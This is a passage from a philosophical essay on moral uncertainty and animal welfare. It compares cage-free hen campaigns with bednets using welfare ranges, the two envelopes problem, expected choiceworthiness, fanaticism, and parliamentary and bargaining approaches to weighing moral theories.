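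One reader replied with the example of Sarah, who can spend her life in a machine that gives her constant bliss. Many people think she would be better off with an ordinary life of modest pleasures and real friendships. Rethink Priorities' estimate is consistent with this view. If bliss is worth 100, an ordinary life with 25 units of pleasure and half of the 200 available units of other goods is worth 125. But if Sarah's ordinary life contained only a tenth of the possible other goods and was still better than bliss, all those goods together would have to be worth more than 750, and a human's total range would be more than 8.5 times the hedonistic one. If her life contained only a twentieth of them, the range would be more than 16 times as wide. This objection matters for bednets because they save lives that contain friendships and knowledge as well as pleasure.

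If the hen's range were a third as wide, the top figure for cage-free campaigns would fall from 1,000 to about 333 healthy life-years per $1,000, still far more than bednets achieve. The bottom figure would fall from 70 to 23, slightly less than bednets achieve. Fischer has suggested that many animal campaigns would look very good even if goods other than pleasure made the human range a hundred times wider relative to an animal's. On these figures, however, cage-free campaigns would then achieve at most 10 healthy life-years per $1,000, fewer than bednets.

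The project's other main ethical assumption is unitarianism. Rethink Priorities considers the alternative, hierarchy, "very hard to defend" and points to critical reviews of Kagan's book. Someone who finds hierarchy convincing can apply a status multiplier like Kagan's to the estimates, though research on hens cannot settle which multiplier to use. Cage-free campaigns would still beat bednets with a multiplier above 0.025 if the top figure is right, or above about 0.36 if the bottom figure is.

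Someone who rejects both assumptions has to apply both discounts. Dividing by three to account for goods other than pleasure and multiplying by 0.1 for status would lower the top figure to 33, only slightly above the figure for bednets.

### Why a smaller number does not represent Kant

The explainer suggests that people who reject utilitarianism can still use welfare ranges, because the ranges describe what animals can feel, not how much animals matter. That is true of the ranges, but the comparison with bednets also involves converting hens' suffering into human life-years, adding up the results for millions of hens, and treating the largest total as the best use of money. Most of the other theories reject at least one of these steps.

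Carruthers could accept that hens feel pain a third as intense as a human's but refuse to convert that pain into human life-years, because he denies that it gives hens any moral claim. Giving hens a very low weight would misrepresent his view, and Kant's, because enough hens would then outweigh a person.

Korsgaard rejects adding up benefits to different animals, so she cannot multiply the benefit to one animal by 50 million. Palmer could use such totals to choose between groups of animals that people have harmed, but not to establish a duty to help wild shrimp. A contractualist who accepts trustees for animals could use a hen's welfare range to judge how strongly her trustee might object to a cage. But the trustee would speak only for that hen, so the objection could not draw on the combined suffering of millions.

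Some of the traits the project studies, such as self-control, are closer to what Kantians care about, but the project uses them only as evidence of how strongly an animal feels. A Kantian who wanted to know whether pigs are rational agents would have to check what the original research on each trait shows about reasoning.

### The two envelopes problem

People who are unsure about a hen's moral weight might average their estimates. Suppose someone thinks a hen's welfare is equally likely to count a tenth or a thousandth as much as a person's. They can help either 100 hens or one person, with equal benefits apart from this difference in weight. The average depends on whether they measure everything in human units or hen units.

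| | If a hen counts for 1/10 | If a hen counts for 1/1,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human units: 100 hens | 10 | 0.1 | 5.05 |
| Human units: one person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hen units: 100 hens | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hen units: one person | 10 | 1,000 | 505 |

The hens outweigh the humans by about five to one in human units but are outweighed by about the same margin in hen units, although the probabilities and ratios are the same. The average depends mostly on whichever weight gives the larger value. In human units that is the high weight, which makes the hens worth a hundred times more than the low weight does. In hen units it is the low weight, which makes a person worth a hundred times more than the high weight does.

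Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, credits the writer Brian Tomasik with raising this problem for comparisons between species. It is named after a puzzle about two envelopes, one containing twice as much money as the other. The envelope you don't hold seems equally likely to contain half or twice as much as yours, which averages 1.25 times what you have. So it seems you should swap, and then, by the same reasoning, swap back. But if the envelopes contain $10 and $20, you would gain $10 by swapping if you held the smaller amount and lose $10 if you held the larger. The mistake is to treat "what you have" as the same sum in both cases.

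Michael St. Jules proposes holding the value of human welfare fixed, because people know from their own experience how bad suffering is, and learning more about the brain does not change this. If scientists found that humans have 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion, a migraine would hurt just as much as before. But people don't know how much of the same kind of suffering occurs in a hen. St. Jules compares this to discovering that ice is water. People learn that the world contains more water than they thought, but the water they already knew about is as valuable as before.

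Shiller defends the Moral Weight Project in the same way. The project gives humans a value of 1 in every model, so only the value for hens is uncertain. It also assumes hedonism throughout, so all its models treat feeling as what matters. They differ on the factual question of which traits are evidence of intense feeling.

Critics of Shiller's essay asked what would happen if humans met aliens who reasoned in the same way. Each species would treat the value of its own welfare as fixed and might conclude that the other species probably matters more. Each would then rescue a member of the other species before one of its own, though their situations are exactly alike. Shiller accepts that this is odd, but replies that each side has evidence the other lacks, because each knows only what its own experiences are like.

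His reply explains why the two sides can disagree, but it doesn't show that either is right to favour the other. A critic can fairly say that a method that goes wrong with aliens may also go wrong with hens. But measuring moral weight in hen units would not help, since people understand a hen's pain only by comparing it with their own. If hens might feel nothing, a person could also be worth infinitely many hens, which would make the average useless.

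St. Jules admits that holding human welfare fixed does not fully solve the problem, because people may also be unsure how different parts of human welfare compare. Suppose a hen's welfare range is 0.33 of a human's if only pleasure and pain matter, and 0.11 if other goods make the human range three times as wide. With the total human range as the unit and equal credence in each view, the hen's average is 0.22. With human pain as the unit, the hen's range stays at 0.33 while the human range averages 2, so the hen gets about 0.17 of the human range. St. Jules suggests doing the calculation separately for each unit and then combining the answers by a method that doesn't require a common scale.

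St. Jules expects the results to favour animals fairly strongly. If any reason that applies to a human is at least half as likely to apply to a chicken, with at least a hundredth of the strength, a chicken's expected weight is at least 0.005 of a human's. But if the figure of 1,000 for cage-free campaigns assumes a weight near 0.46, a weight of 0.005 would reduce it to about 11, less than half the figure for bednets. Hens' welfare could therefore matter in setting a budget, and bednets could still be the better use of the money. He thinks a chicken may well suffer at least half as intensely as a human, which would put the campaigns far ahead of bednets.

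Holding human welfare fixed works best when the uncertainty is about what hens feel. Someone torn between Singer and Kant is unsure instead about what makes anyone matter, because the two theories disagree on that. Shiller thinks theories can share a scale if they value the same thing for the same reasons. For example, a hedonist and someone who values both pleasure and autonomy can use pain as their common unit. It is less clear what Kant and Singer share. St. Jules leaves open whether Kant's reasons for respecting people are the same reasons that Regan and Korsgaard extend to animals, or a different kind that may not be measurable on the same scale.

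Whether animal or human causes come out ahead can depend on the scale used to compare ethical theories. *Multiplier Arguments are often flawed* describes a case in which animal causes do 500 times as much good as human causes if hedonism is true, but human causes do 1,000 units of good and animal causes do 1 if it is false. If hedonism has a 50% probability of being true, and under it animal causes do 500 units of good and human causes do 1, then human causes have the higher expected value, by 500.5 units to 250.5. But if helping humans is worth 1 unit whether or not hedonism is true, and the ratios stay the same, animal causes win by about 250 to 1. Each theory gives a ratio between the two causes, but doesn't determine how much is at stake under that theory compared with another.

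## Expected choiceworthiness and the pull of high stakes

Anthis and Paez rely on the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness to answer people who doubt that animals matter. Under this rule, someone with little credence in Singer's view may still have to act on it, provided enough is at stake if Singer is right. Whether enough is at stake depends on how the stakes on Singer's theory compare with those on a theory such as Kant's.

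### The rule and the argument for it

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend the rule at length. They define an option's choiceworthiness on a theory as the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. As a formula, the expected choiceworthiness of an option A is:

EC(A) = p₁ × C₁(A) + p₂ × C₂(A) + … + pₙ × Cₙ(A)

Here p₁ is the credence in the first theory, and C₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory.

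An example in MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) shows the rule's appeal. Susan, a doctor, has one dose of a drug and three patients with the same illness, a man called Greg and two chimpanzees. The full dose would cure either Greg or both chimpanzees. If she splits it, Greg recovers 99% of his health and each chimpanzee 50%. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. If a full cure is worth 100 for anyone who counts, giving Greg everything is worth 100 on both views. Curing the chimpanzees is worth 0 on one view and 200 on the other, which averages 100. Splitting the dose is worth 99 or 199, one short of the best option on each view, and its average of 149 is the highest of the three.

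In another of MacAskill's examples, Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetable risotto that she would enjoy just as much. She doubts that animal welfare matters, but she loses nothing by choosing the risotto, so it seems clear that she should. Few real choices are this easy. If Jane would enjoy the foie gras more, she has some reason to order it, and she must consider how likely animals are to matter and how bad her choice would be if they do. MacAskill and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the poor. They roughly estimate that 10% credence in his conclusion is enough to make giving the right choice, but less than 1% may not be.

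Their main argument for the rule is that people should treat doubt about morality like doubt about anything else. Some philosophers object that moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise, so it makes no sense to assign them probabilities. MacAskill and colleagues reply that mathematical truths could not have been otherwise either. Yet someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is 7.

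They also describe Sophie, who is certain that she ought not to eat any animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt required different rules, it could be extremely important for her to find out which kind she had before ordering dinner, which seems absurd.

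Sophie's case is persuasive partly because she already knows how bad it would be to eat a person. Someone torn between Singer's theory and Kant's has no agreed measure of how bad the possible wrong would be. MacAskill and colleagues accept this limitation and defend this form of the rule only for theories whose stakes people can compare.

### How much credence is enough

Suppose that a utilitarian theory scores an animal project at 1,000 and a human project at 10, while a rival theory scores them at 0 and 100. If p is someone's credence in the utilitarian theory and the rest of their credence is in the rival, the animal project has the higher expected choiceworthiness when

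1,000p > 10p + 100(1 − p)

This is true when p is greater than 100/1,090, or about 9.2%. The threshold depends only on the gaps between the scores. The animal project leads by 990 on one theory and trails by 100 on the other, so the threshold is 100 divided by the sum of the two gaps.

| Utilitarian scores (animal project, human project) | Animal project's lead | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10 | 990 | 9.2% |
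| 10,000 and 10 | 9,990 | 1.0% |
| 100 and 1 | 99 | 50.3% |

The second row might represent a discovery, for example that the project would help ten times as many hens. The third row requires no discovery, because it only divides all the utilitarian theory's scores by ten. This changes the unit but none of the theory's judgements, and the animal project still scores a hundred times as high as the human one. Yet the animal project now comes out ahead only if the person has more than half their credence in the utilitarian theory, when less than a tenth was enough before.

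### Why theories may share no unit

One way to try to avoid an arbitrary unit is to find something that has equal value under two theories and measure everything else against it. MacAskill and colleagues show that this can fail even for closely related theories.

They compare utilitarianism with a square-root priority view like the one in the mouse and person example. Annie and Betty are both 16, and a doctor has a drug that would give each of them nine more years. Saving Betty as well as Annie adds 25 − 16 = 9 units on the utilitarian theory and √25 − √16 = 1 on the priority view. If saving her is equally important on both theories, one priority unit equals nine utilitarian units. But if the women are 64, saving Betty still adds 9 utilitarian units but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, priority units, so one priority unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones. The exchange rate therefore depends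 on whose life the doctor saves.

Tarsney argues in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* that some theories nevertheless have enough in common to share a unit. His example is Clara, who is certain that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is too. If she has no doubt about how much a given pleasure matters, she can measure everything in units of pleasure. She then counts an option's pleasure in full and multiplies its beauty by her credence that beauty has value.

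Singer's and Kagan's theories look similar enough for this method, because both give moral standing to hens and people. Suppose a donor has equal credence in Singer's view and in a hierarchical view that counts hens' interests at a tenth of their full weight. With hens' interests at full weight, a hen project does four times as much good as a clinic. If both views place the same value on helping people, the clinic scores 1 on each, while the hen project scores 4 on Singer's view and 0.4 on the hierarchical one, an average of 2.2. If both views instead place the same value on helping hens, the hierarchical view counts people ten times as much as Singer's does, so the clinic averages 5.5 and the hen project 4. This is the two envelopes problem again, but studying hens cannot solve it here because the uncertainty is about ethics.

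Tarsney would look to the reasons behind each theory. The donor should hold the value of human welfare fixed if Kagan thinks a hen's low status reduces the importance of its pain, and the value of hen welfare fixed if he thinks personhood adds importance. If this is unspecified in the theory, the donor may still be able to narrow the range of reasonable exchange rates, and sometimes one project is better at every rate in that range.

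Theories built on absolute prohibitions may share a different method. Tarsney imagines David, who thinks a prohibition applies whenever an act would more likely than not violate it. If David is certain that nobody may kill a being with a right to life, but has only 30% credence that pigs have that right, his method permits him to kill a pig. David takes moral doubt into account, but a small credence in animal rights does not restrict what he does.

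Tarsney has no general way to compare utilitarianism with absolutist theories, but he notes that some comparisons still seem obvious. Killing an innocent person, for example, seems to matter more if Kant is right than preventing $1,000 of damage to a car does if utilitarianism is right. He also argues that being unable to compare some theories is no reason to stop comparing others. This is a good defence of the rule, but it helps animals less than it may seem to, because the doubt that matters most to the case for inclusion is often between theories like Singer's and Carruthers's, which have very little in common.

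Some theories may provide no scores at all. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of the Ten Commandments, which forbid lying and coveting without specifying how bad either is. Jennifer Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* calls finding a common unit the "easy problem". The hard problem concerns theories that only rank options, and a ranking can't be averaged with a numerical score.

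Carr suspects that few believable theories are this uninformative. A theory that ranked giving $5,000 to charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, would be absurd if it could not also imply that the bombing is much worse than either donation. She proposes representing vague theories by a range of scores, much as Chile's latitude is a range from 17 to 56 degrees south.

A range may be too wide to help. Suppose a Kantian can say only that the human project leads by somewhere between 20 and 2,000 units. With the original utilitarian scores, the credence in utilitarianism needed to favor the animal project could then be anywhere from 2% to 67%, so the formula would give no clear answer to a person with 10% credence. On some of the decision rules that Carr considers, both projects would be permissible, so people would not be required to give priority to animals.

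### Giving every theory the same spread

When theories score options but share no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues recommend rescaling the scores so that each theory's scores have the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers are spread. For each theory, this means subtracting the average score from every option's score and dividing the result by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

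In the example, the utilitarian scores of 1,000 and 10 average 505, and each lies 495 from that average. Subtracting 505 and dividing by 495 turns them into +1 and −1. The same method turns the rival's scores of 0 and 100 into −1 and +1. The table shows what happens when someone has 10% credence in the utilitarian theory.

| | Original scores | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| Animal project | 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100 | 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8 |
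| Human project | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 91 | −0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8 |

The human project now wins easily. With only two options, equal variance gives every theory that ranks one above the other the same gap between them, so the option with more credence behind it always wins, and the hundredfold difference on the utilitarian theory no longer matters.

Adding a third option can reverse the result again. Suppose the director could also steal the money, which scores 0 on the utilitarian theory and −1,000 on the rival. Most of the rival's spread now comes from its low score for theft, so rescaling shrinks the human project's advantage on that theory. The animal project then needs only about 8.7% credence, so it narrowly wins at 10%, even though the director was never considering theft. Measuring the spread over every possible option, not just the available ones, would prevent this, but people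 would then have to decide how to weight an enormous number of imaginary options. MacAskill and colleagues also discuss the related objection that describing one option as two can change a theory's variance.

They defend equal variance as the best way to give theories with the same credence an "equal say". Ted Lockhart's older proposal gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. They apply Lockhart's proposal to someone with 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which nearly every act is either permissible or absolutely wrong. If the two theories have the same range, telling a lie on the absolutist theory is as bad as causing all that agony on the utilitarian one, so the person could not lie even to save their family from a murderer at the door. Equal variance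 avoids this by shrinking the range of the absolutist theory, whose options all lie at the two extremes.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that giving theories equal influence is sometimes the wrong aim. He imagines someone with equal credence in Singer's very demanding view of aid to the poor and in Dudeism, a comic religion inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski*, which advises people to take it easy. It seems obvious that this person should spend much more of their time and money on helping others than on bowling, but equal influence would mean that Dudeism affects their choices as much as Singer's view does.

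MacAskill and colleagues could answer that they recommend equal variance only when nobody can compare the stakes, whereas everyone can see that Singer's view puts more at stake than Dudeism. This is reasonable, but it leaves much to judgement in the case of animals. Someone who thinks the utilitarian's concern for millions of hens is plainly more serious than the rival's preference for a clinic will use the original scores, while someone who sees no basis for that comparison will use equal variance and fund the clinic.

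### Swamping and fanaticism

When people can compare theories, they face a different problem, which philosophers call swamping. A theory held with very low credence can decide the outcome because it implies very high stakes. Makins observes that swamping comes from the same feature that makes the rule attractive. The rule lets a small chance of a grave wrong outweigh a probable small benefit, just as people wear seatbelts although a crash is unlikely, but it sets no limit on how small that chance may be.

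Baker gives an extreme example. Someone has 99.999% credence in a moderate theory on which one option scores 10 and another scores 5, and 0.001% credence in a theory on which the first scores 5 and the second scores a million. The first option has an expected choiceworthiness of about 10 and the second about 15. Under the rule, this person should choose the second option, even though they are almost certain it is wrong. Baker calls such verdicts fanatical.

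Such theories are easy to construct if choiceworthiness has a universal scale independent of any particular theory, as MacAskill and colleagues believe. Every theory then has an "amplified" version with the same principles but higher stakes. Suppose someone has 9% credence in the utilitarian theory with scores of 100 and 1, 1% in a version amplified a hundred times, with scores of 10,000 and 100, and the other 90% in the rival. The original version contributes about 9 units to the animal project's lead and the amplified version contributes 99, for a total of about 108, which outweighs the rival's 90. The animal project wins because of the 1% credence in the amplified version, and it is hard to say what could count as evidence for or against that version.

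Defenders reply that doubt about facts raises the same problem. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises to produce an astronomical amount of good in exchange for someone's wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the promised good is large enough, the probability-weighted average favours handing over the wallet. MacAskill and colleagues expect that a solution to this problem will probably also solve the one raised by moral doubt.

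Baker doubts that the solutions carry over. One solution is to cap how much any outcome can count. He considers a curve on which a score of 10 counts for nearly 10, but a million counts for only 100. With this cap, the fanatical theory in his example no longer wins. The cap would also raise the credence needed for the animal project in the two-project example from 9.2% to about 46%. But it hides real differences in stakes. If one theory puts 100,000 at stake and another 10,000, both count as about 100, and the second wins with 51% credence. Someone may also be unsure whether to use the cap, and the stakes look far higher without it.

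Another solution is to ignore possibilities that people know to be false, such as the mugger's story. Baker replies that people don't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. For example, Kant and other serious philosophers have defended absolute prohibitions, and ruling them out would be overconfident.

Absolute prohibitions are especially difficult because they seem to outweigh any finite good. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that someone with 1% credence in a theory that forbids lying even to save a life should also be unsure how that theory compares with utilitarianism. On one comparison, saving a life matters equally on both theories, so the wrong of lying is of a higher order than anything on the utilitarian theory. On another, lying is equally bad on both, so saving a life on the utilitarian theory has that higher-order importance too. The rule recommends the lie if the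 person's credence in the second comparison is at least a ninety-ninth of their credence in the prohibition. This avoids an implausible verdict, but only by letting a utilitarian theory have overriding stakes as well.

Makins argues that swamping and the lack of a common unit both come from asking how much value a theory assigns to an option. He thinks people should instead ask how much they would want the option if the theory were true. The strength of one person's desires provides a single scale, even for theories without numbers. For example, someone can imagine that the Ten Commandments are correct and decide how much they would then want to avoid lying. Swamping becomes less common because people need not care a thousand times as much about something that a theory ranks a thousand times as high.

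For example, supposing utilitarianism is true, the director might want the animal project with a strength of only 300, not 1,000. If the other scores stay the same, the project needs about 26% credence in utilitarianism to come out ahead. A director who would be indifferent to hens even if utilitarianism were true could fund the clinic at any credence in it short of certainty.

Makins accepts that such a person might deserve moral criticism but denies that they are irrational, because he takes rationality here to mean pursuing one's own ends effectively. His proposal deals well with fanatical theories, but it is much less useful for persuading doubters to include animals, because the people who most need persuading may be those who would care least about animals if animals turned out to matter. Makins also concedes that swamping would return for anyone whose desires matched the stakes on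 each theory, and some philosophers think true moral conviction requires that match.

### When other theories see higher stakes

Animals do well in the original example because the utilitarian theory has the larger gap between the two projects, not because the formula favours them. If the rival theory were amplified so that its scores were a hundred times larger, the animal project would come out ahead only with about 91% credence or more in the utilitarian theory. Baker says that, if some form of contractualism is true, it may be "incredibly morally important" to act in ways that people can justify to one another, and on Carruthers's form of contractualism, people cannot owe hens a justification.

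Future people may outnumber even farm animals. Longtermism is roughly the view that many choices today have very high stakes because they affect a huge number of future people. Suppose the director could also fund a project to reduce the risk of human extinction. They have 10% credence in the original utilitarian theory, 89% in its rival, and 1% in a longtermist theory on which the extinction project scores a million and the other two projects score 0. If the extinction project scores 0 on the first two theories, its expected choiceworthiness is 10,000, compared with 100 for the animal project and 90 for the human one.

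Utilitarians who care about hens cannot easily dismiss this result. Baker notes that longtermism arguably follows from the view that people should produce as much total welfare as possible, and the same view makes the number of hens so important. Anthis and Paez could answer that changing attitudes to animals now may prevent suffering on a vast scale later. That would support campaigns with lasting effects, but the case for freeing hens alive today would then depend mostly on how doing so affected future beings.

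Absolute prohibitions can also override the interests of animals. Suppose the director promised to spend donors' money on a clinic. If the director has 0.1% credence in a theory that scores breaking this promise at −1,000,000, that theory subtracts 1,000 units from the animal project's expected choiceworthiness, ten times what the utilitarian theory adds. In other cases, prohibitions protect animals. Someone with a little credence in an absolutist version of Regan's view might have to stop a vaccine trial on monkeys, however many people the vaccine would save.

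If one theory gives infinite weight to keeping the promise and another gives infinite weight to freeing the hens, the formula produces no answer, because subtracting one infinity from another has no defined result. Baker considers the suggestion that people choose whichever option has the better chance of an infinitely good result. He thinks this would lead them to leave philosophy for comparative religion and mysticism, in search of theories with ever higher stakes. The finite good the director could do for hens or patients would then make no difference to the decision.

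## Voting and bargaining among moral theories

Under expected choiceworthiness, a theory's influence grows without limit as its stakes rise. Several other rules make influence depend mainly on credence. The simplest is My Favourite Theory, under which people follow whichever theory they think most likely to be true. The charity director has 60% credence in a theory on which animals have no moral standing, so under this rule they would fund the clinic however many hens the money could help.

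*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares several rules using the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least.

| Kira's theories | Credence | Dishes permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| Pigs count but clams do not | 30% | Linguine |
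| All animals count | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine or lentil curry |

My Favourite Theory picks the pie, although Kira has 60% credence in theories that forbid it. A related rule, My Favourite Option, picks the dish most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine at 50%. Neither rule's choice depends on how bad a mistake would be. Newberry and Ord think expected choiceworthiness would probably favour the curry, because Kira would lose only some pleasure by choosing it, while the other dishes may involve a serious wrong.

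### Counting theories

My Favourite Theory also depends on how people count theories. Suppose someone has 40% credence in Carruthers's view and 20% each in Singer's, Regan's and Korsgaard's. They think animals probably have moral standing, but under this rule they should follow Carruthers. If they counted the other three views as versions of one theory, that theory would have 60% credence and they should follow it instead.

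Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, discusses one way to settle this, which counts two views as one theory only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which the views disagree. Singer's and Regan's views would then count as separate theories, since they disagree about the farmer who kills painlessly, and animals would lose out because their defenders differ over details. In reply to a similar complaint, Gustafsson argues that anyone who thinks certain views belong together must have some principle for grouping them, and that My Favourite Theory could use that principle instead. This defends My Favourite Theory, but a person without such a principle still doesn't know which theory is their favourite.

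Gustafsson also does not accept the complaint that My Favourite Theory ignores stakes, because it assumes that people can compare stakes across theories. He rejects the rule because following it can have a lower expected value than an alternative, whichever theory is true. Suppose a donor is equally torn between a human-centred theory and one that counts animals, and knows that a new argument will soon shift their credences to 60% and 40%, but not which theory it will favour. They will then choose between the newly favoured theory's best project, worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, the donor chooses the favoured theory's best project whichever way the credences shift. If the human-centred theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so the expected value of following the rule is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 ×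 1, or 3.4. The expected value is the same if the other theory is true, whereas always choosing the compromise would be worth 4 on either theory.

A donor who follows the rule therefore carries out a plan that is worse in expectation on every theory they take seriously. This result doesn't depend on comparing theories with each other. Gustafsson shows that equal variance has the same problem, since it makes the same choices as My Favourite Theory here because the donor always has just two options.

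### A parliament of theories

In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The number of theories on each side then matters less, because sixty delegates who want to protect hens have sixty votes whether they represent one theory or three.

An ordinary majority vote would let 51 delegates ignore the other 49. Newberry and Ord prefer a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, with time for delegates to negotiate before they vote. Ten delegates would have a 10% chance of winning, so even a large majority would have a reason to offer them something. But a lottery could also pick an option that almost everyone rejects. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates negotiate as if there will be a lottery, but that the person takes the option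 with the most votes. This can work because the delegates are imaginary and can be assumed not to know that the lottery won't happen.

Newberry and Ord expect Kira's parliament to choose the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it. That is doubtful if dinner is the only item on the agenda. The forty delegates who care only about human welfare like the curry least, and fifty others find the linguine acceptable. The forty would have good reason to accept the curry only if other delegates offered them votes on something they cared about more.

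Voting can also produce cycles. Suppose a person has equal credence in three theories. The first ranks a clinic above hens and hens above shrimp, the second ranks hens above shrimp and shrimp above the clinic, and the third ranks shrimp above the clinic and the clinic above hens. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer the clinic to hens, two-thirds prefer hens to shrimp, and two-thirds prefer shrimp to the clinic. The person's choice will depend on which pair they are considering. Newberry and Ord call this a major defect, but they think almost any rule that avoids fanaticism will have it.

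Approval voting is simpler. Each delegate approves or disapproves of every possible division of the money, and the division with the most approvals wins. This favours projects that many theories support, even if no theory ranks them first. But delegates need a threshold for approval. The director's human-centred delegates will approve an equal split between the clinic and the hens if they require at least half of what they could hope for, but not if they require 80%. Davis (2025), in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, points out that no threshold is more natural than the others.

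### Splitting the budget

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) begins from the common intuition that a donor torn between theories should divide the money in proportion to their credence in each. With a million dollars, the charity director would give $850,000 to the clinic, which two of the three theories favour, and $150,000 to the hens. Under expected choiceworthiness, on the original figures, all the money would go to the hens unless the benefits of further spending fell off. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna appear to give away billions of dollars in a roughly proportional way.

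Splitting can also be foolish. In an example from the same paper, a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mine shaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the rest, half-blocking both kills every animal, and doing nothing leaves six giraffes and twelve canaries alive. Someone is equally torn between Singer's view, which here counts all the animals equally, and Kagan's, which here counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Half-blocking both shafts would be the worst choice on both views. Counting each giraffe as one unit, tossing a coin to decide which shaft to block would save an average of 15 units on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Doing nothing would save 18 and 9, so delegates for the two views would agree on it.

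Kaczmarek and colleagues treat each theory as owning a share of a person's resources, which its delegates may use or trade. Lloyd develops the same idea in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. The delegates split the resources only if they cannot find a deal that is better for all of them.

### A bargain over eggs and a grant

To predict which deal the delegates would make, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a formula by the mathematician John Nash. With two theories, the delegates choose the option A that gives the largest product:

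(C₁(A) − C₁(d)) × (C₂(A) − C₂(d))

C₁ and C₂ are the option's choiceworthiness on each theory, and d is the fallback, the outcome if there is no deal. Each bracket is one theory's gain from the deal. Kaczmarek and colleagues use credence to set the fallback. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) instead raise each bracket to the power of the person's credence in that theory.

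Suppose a hospital manager has 80% credence in a human-centred theory and 20% in one that gives moral weight to hens. The manager must decide which eggs the hospital buys and how to divide a grant between a clinic and a hen sanctuary. On the human-centred theory, buying only cheap eggs from caged hens is worth 1, and giving the whole grant to the clinic is worth 9. On the other theory, buying only cage-free eggs is worth 9, because the hospital uses so many, and giving the whole grant to the sanctuary is worth 1. Partial measures are worth proportionally less.

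| Outcome | Human-centred theory | Theory that counts hens |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback: both budgets split by credence | 8 | 2 |
| Caged eggs, grant to clinic | 10 | 0 |
| Cage-free eggs, grant to clinic | 9 | 9 |
| Cage-free eggs, grant to sanctuary | 0 | 10 |

The delegates agree to buy only cage-free eggs and give the whole grant to the clinic, so each side gives up what it cares about least. The human-centred theory gains 1 unit over the fallback and the other theory gains 7, and no other combination gives a larger product of the two gains. In a majority vote, the eighty human-centred delegates would win both decisions and the hens would get nothing. If the manager split both budgets, a fifth of the eggs would be cage-free.

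Hens do well here even though the theory that gives them moral weight has only twenty delegates, because better eggs cost people little. If credence in that theory were only 5%, the human-centred delegates would already expect 9.5 from the fallback, so they would refuse to make all the eggs cage-free. Under Nash's formula, they would still accept cage-free eggs for about 28% of the order in return for the rest of the grant.

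Multiplying either theory's scores by ten would multiply every product by ten, so the deals would stay the same. The delegates therefore don't need a common unit, and larger numbers give a theory no extra influence. Under expected choiceworthiness, by contrast, dividing the scores of the theory that counts hens by ten would make the manager switch back to caged eggs.

### Objections to bargaining

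This bargain works only because the manager makes both decisions together. If the manager decided on the eggs in March and the grant in October, neither side would have anything to trade either time, and the manager would split both budgets, which is worse on both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise this objection with a different pair of decisions, and note that expected choiceworthiness avoids it as long as the decisions are separate matters on each theory.

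Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should consider together everything they can decide now. The manager can settle both budgets in one afternoon, though nobody can plan a whole lifetime at once. The rule is sensible, but it makes the hens' treatment depend partly on how far ahead the manager can plan.

The result also depends on the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates, including the worst result for each theory, following a randomly chosen theory, and doing nothing. Suppose the fallback is the hospital's current practice, which is to buy caged eggs and fund the clinic. The human-centred theory then scores 10 without a deal, so its delegates have no reason to concede anything, and the hens get nothing. People already keep billions of animals on farms, so a fallback based on current practice would often work against animals. Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid this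 by giving each theory its share of the money from the start. That seems fair, but a critic could ask why people should set aside any of their money for a theory they think is probably false.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to how the formula treats chance. In their example, James is choosing between a project against poverty and one for animal welfare, and is unsure how to compare them. If benefits rise steadily with spending, the formula gives the same score to splitting his budget in half and to tossing a coin to decide which project gets all of it. Most people who want to split their donations would not be equally happy with the coin toss. Kaczmarek and colleagues make splitting the budget the fallback, so their donor need not toss a coin. They suggest that when a choice cannot be split and the delegates do not agree, people could take the option with the best chance of winning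 the lottery.

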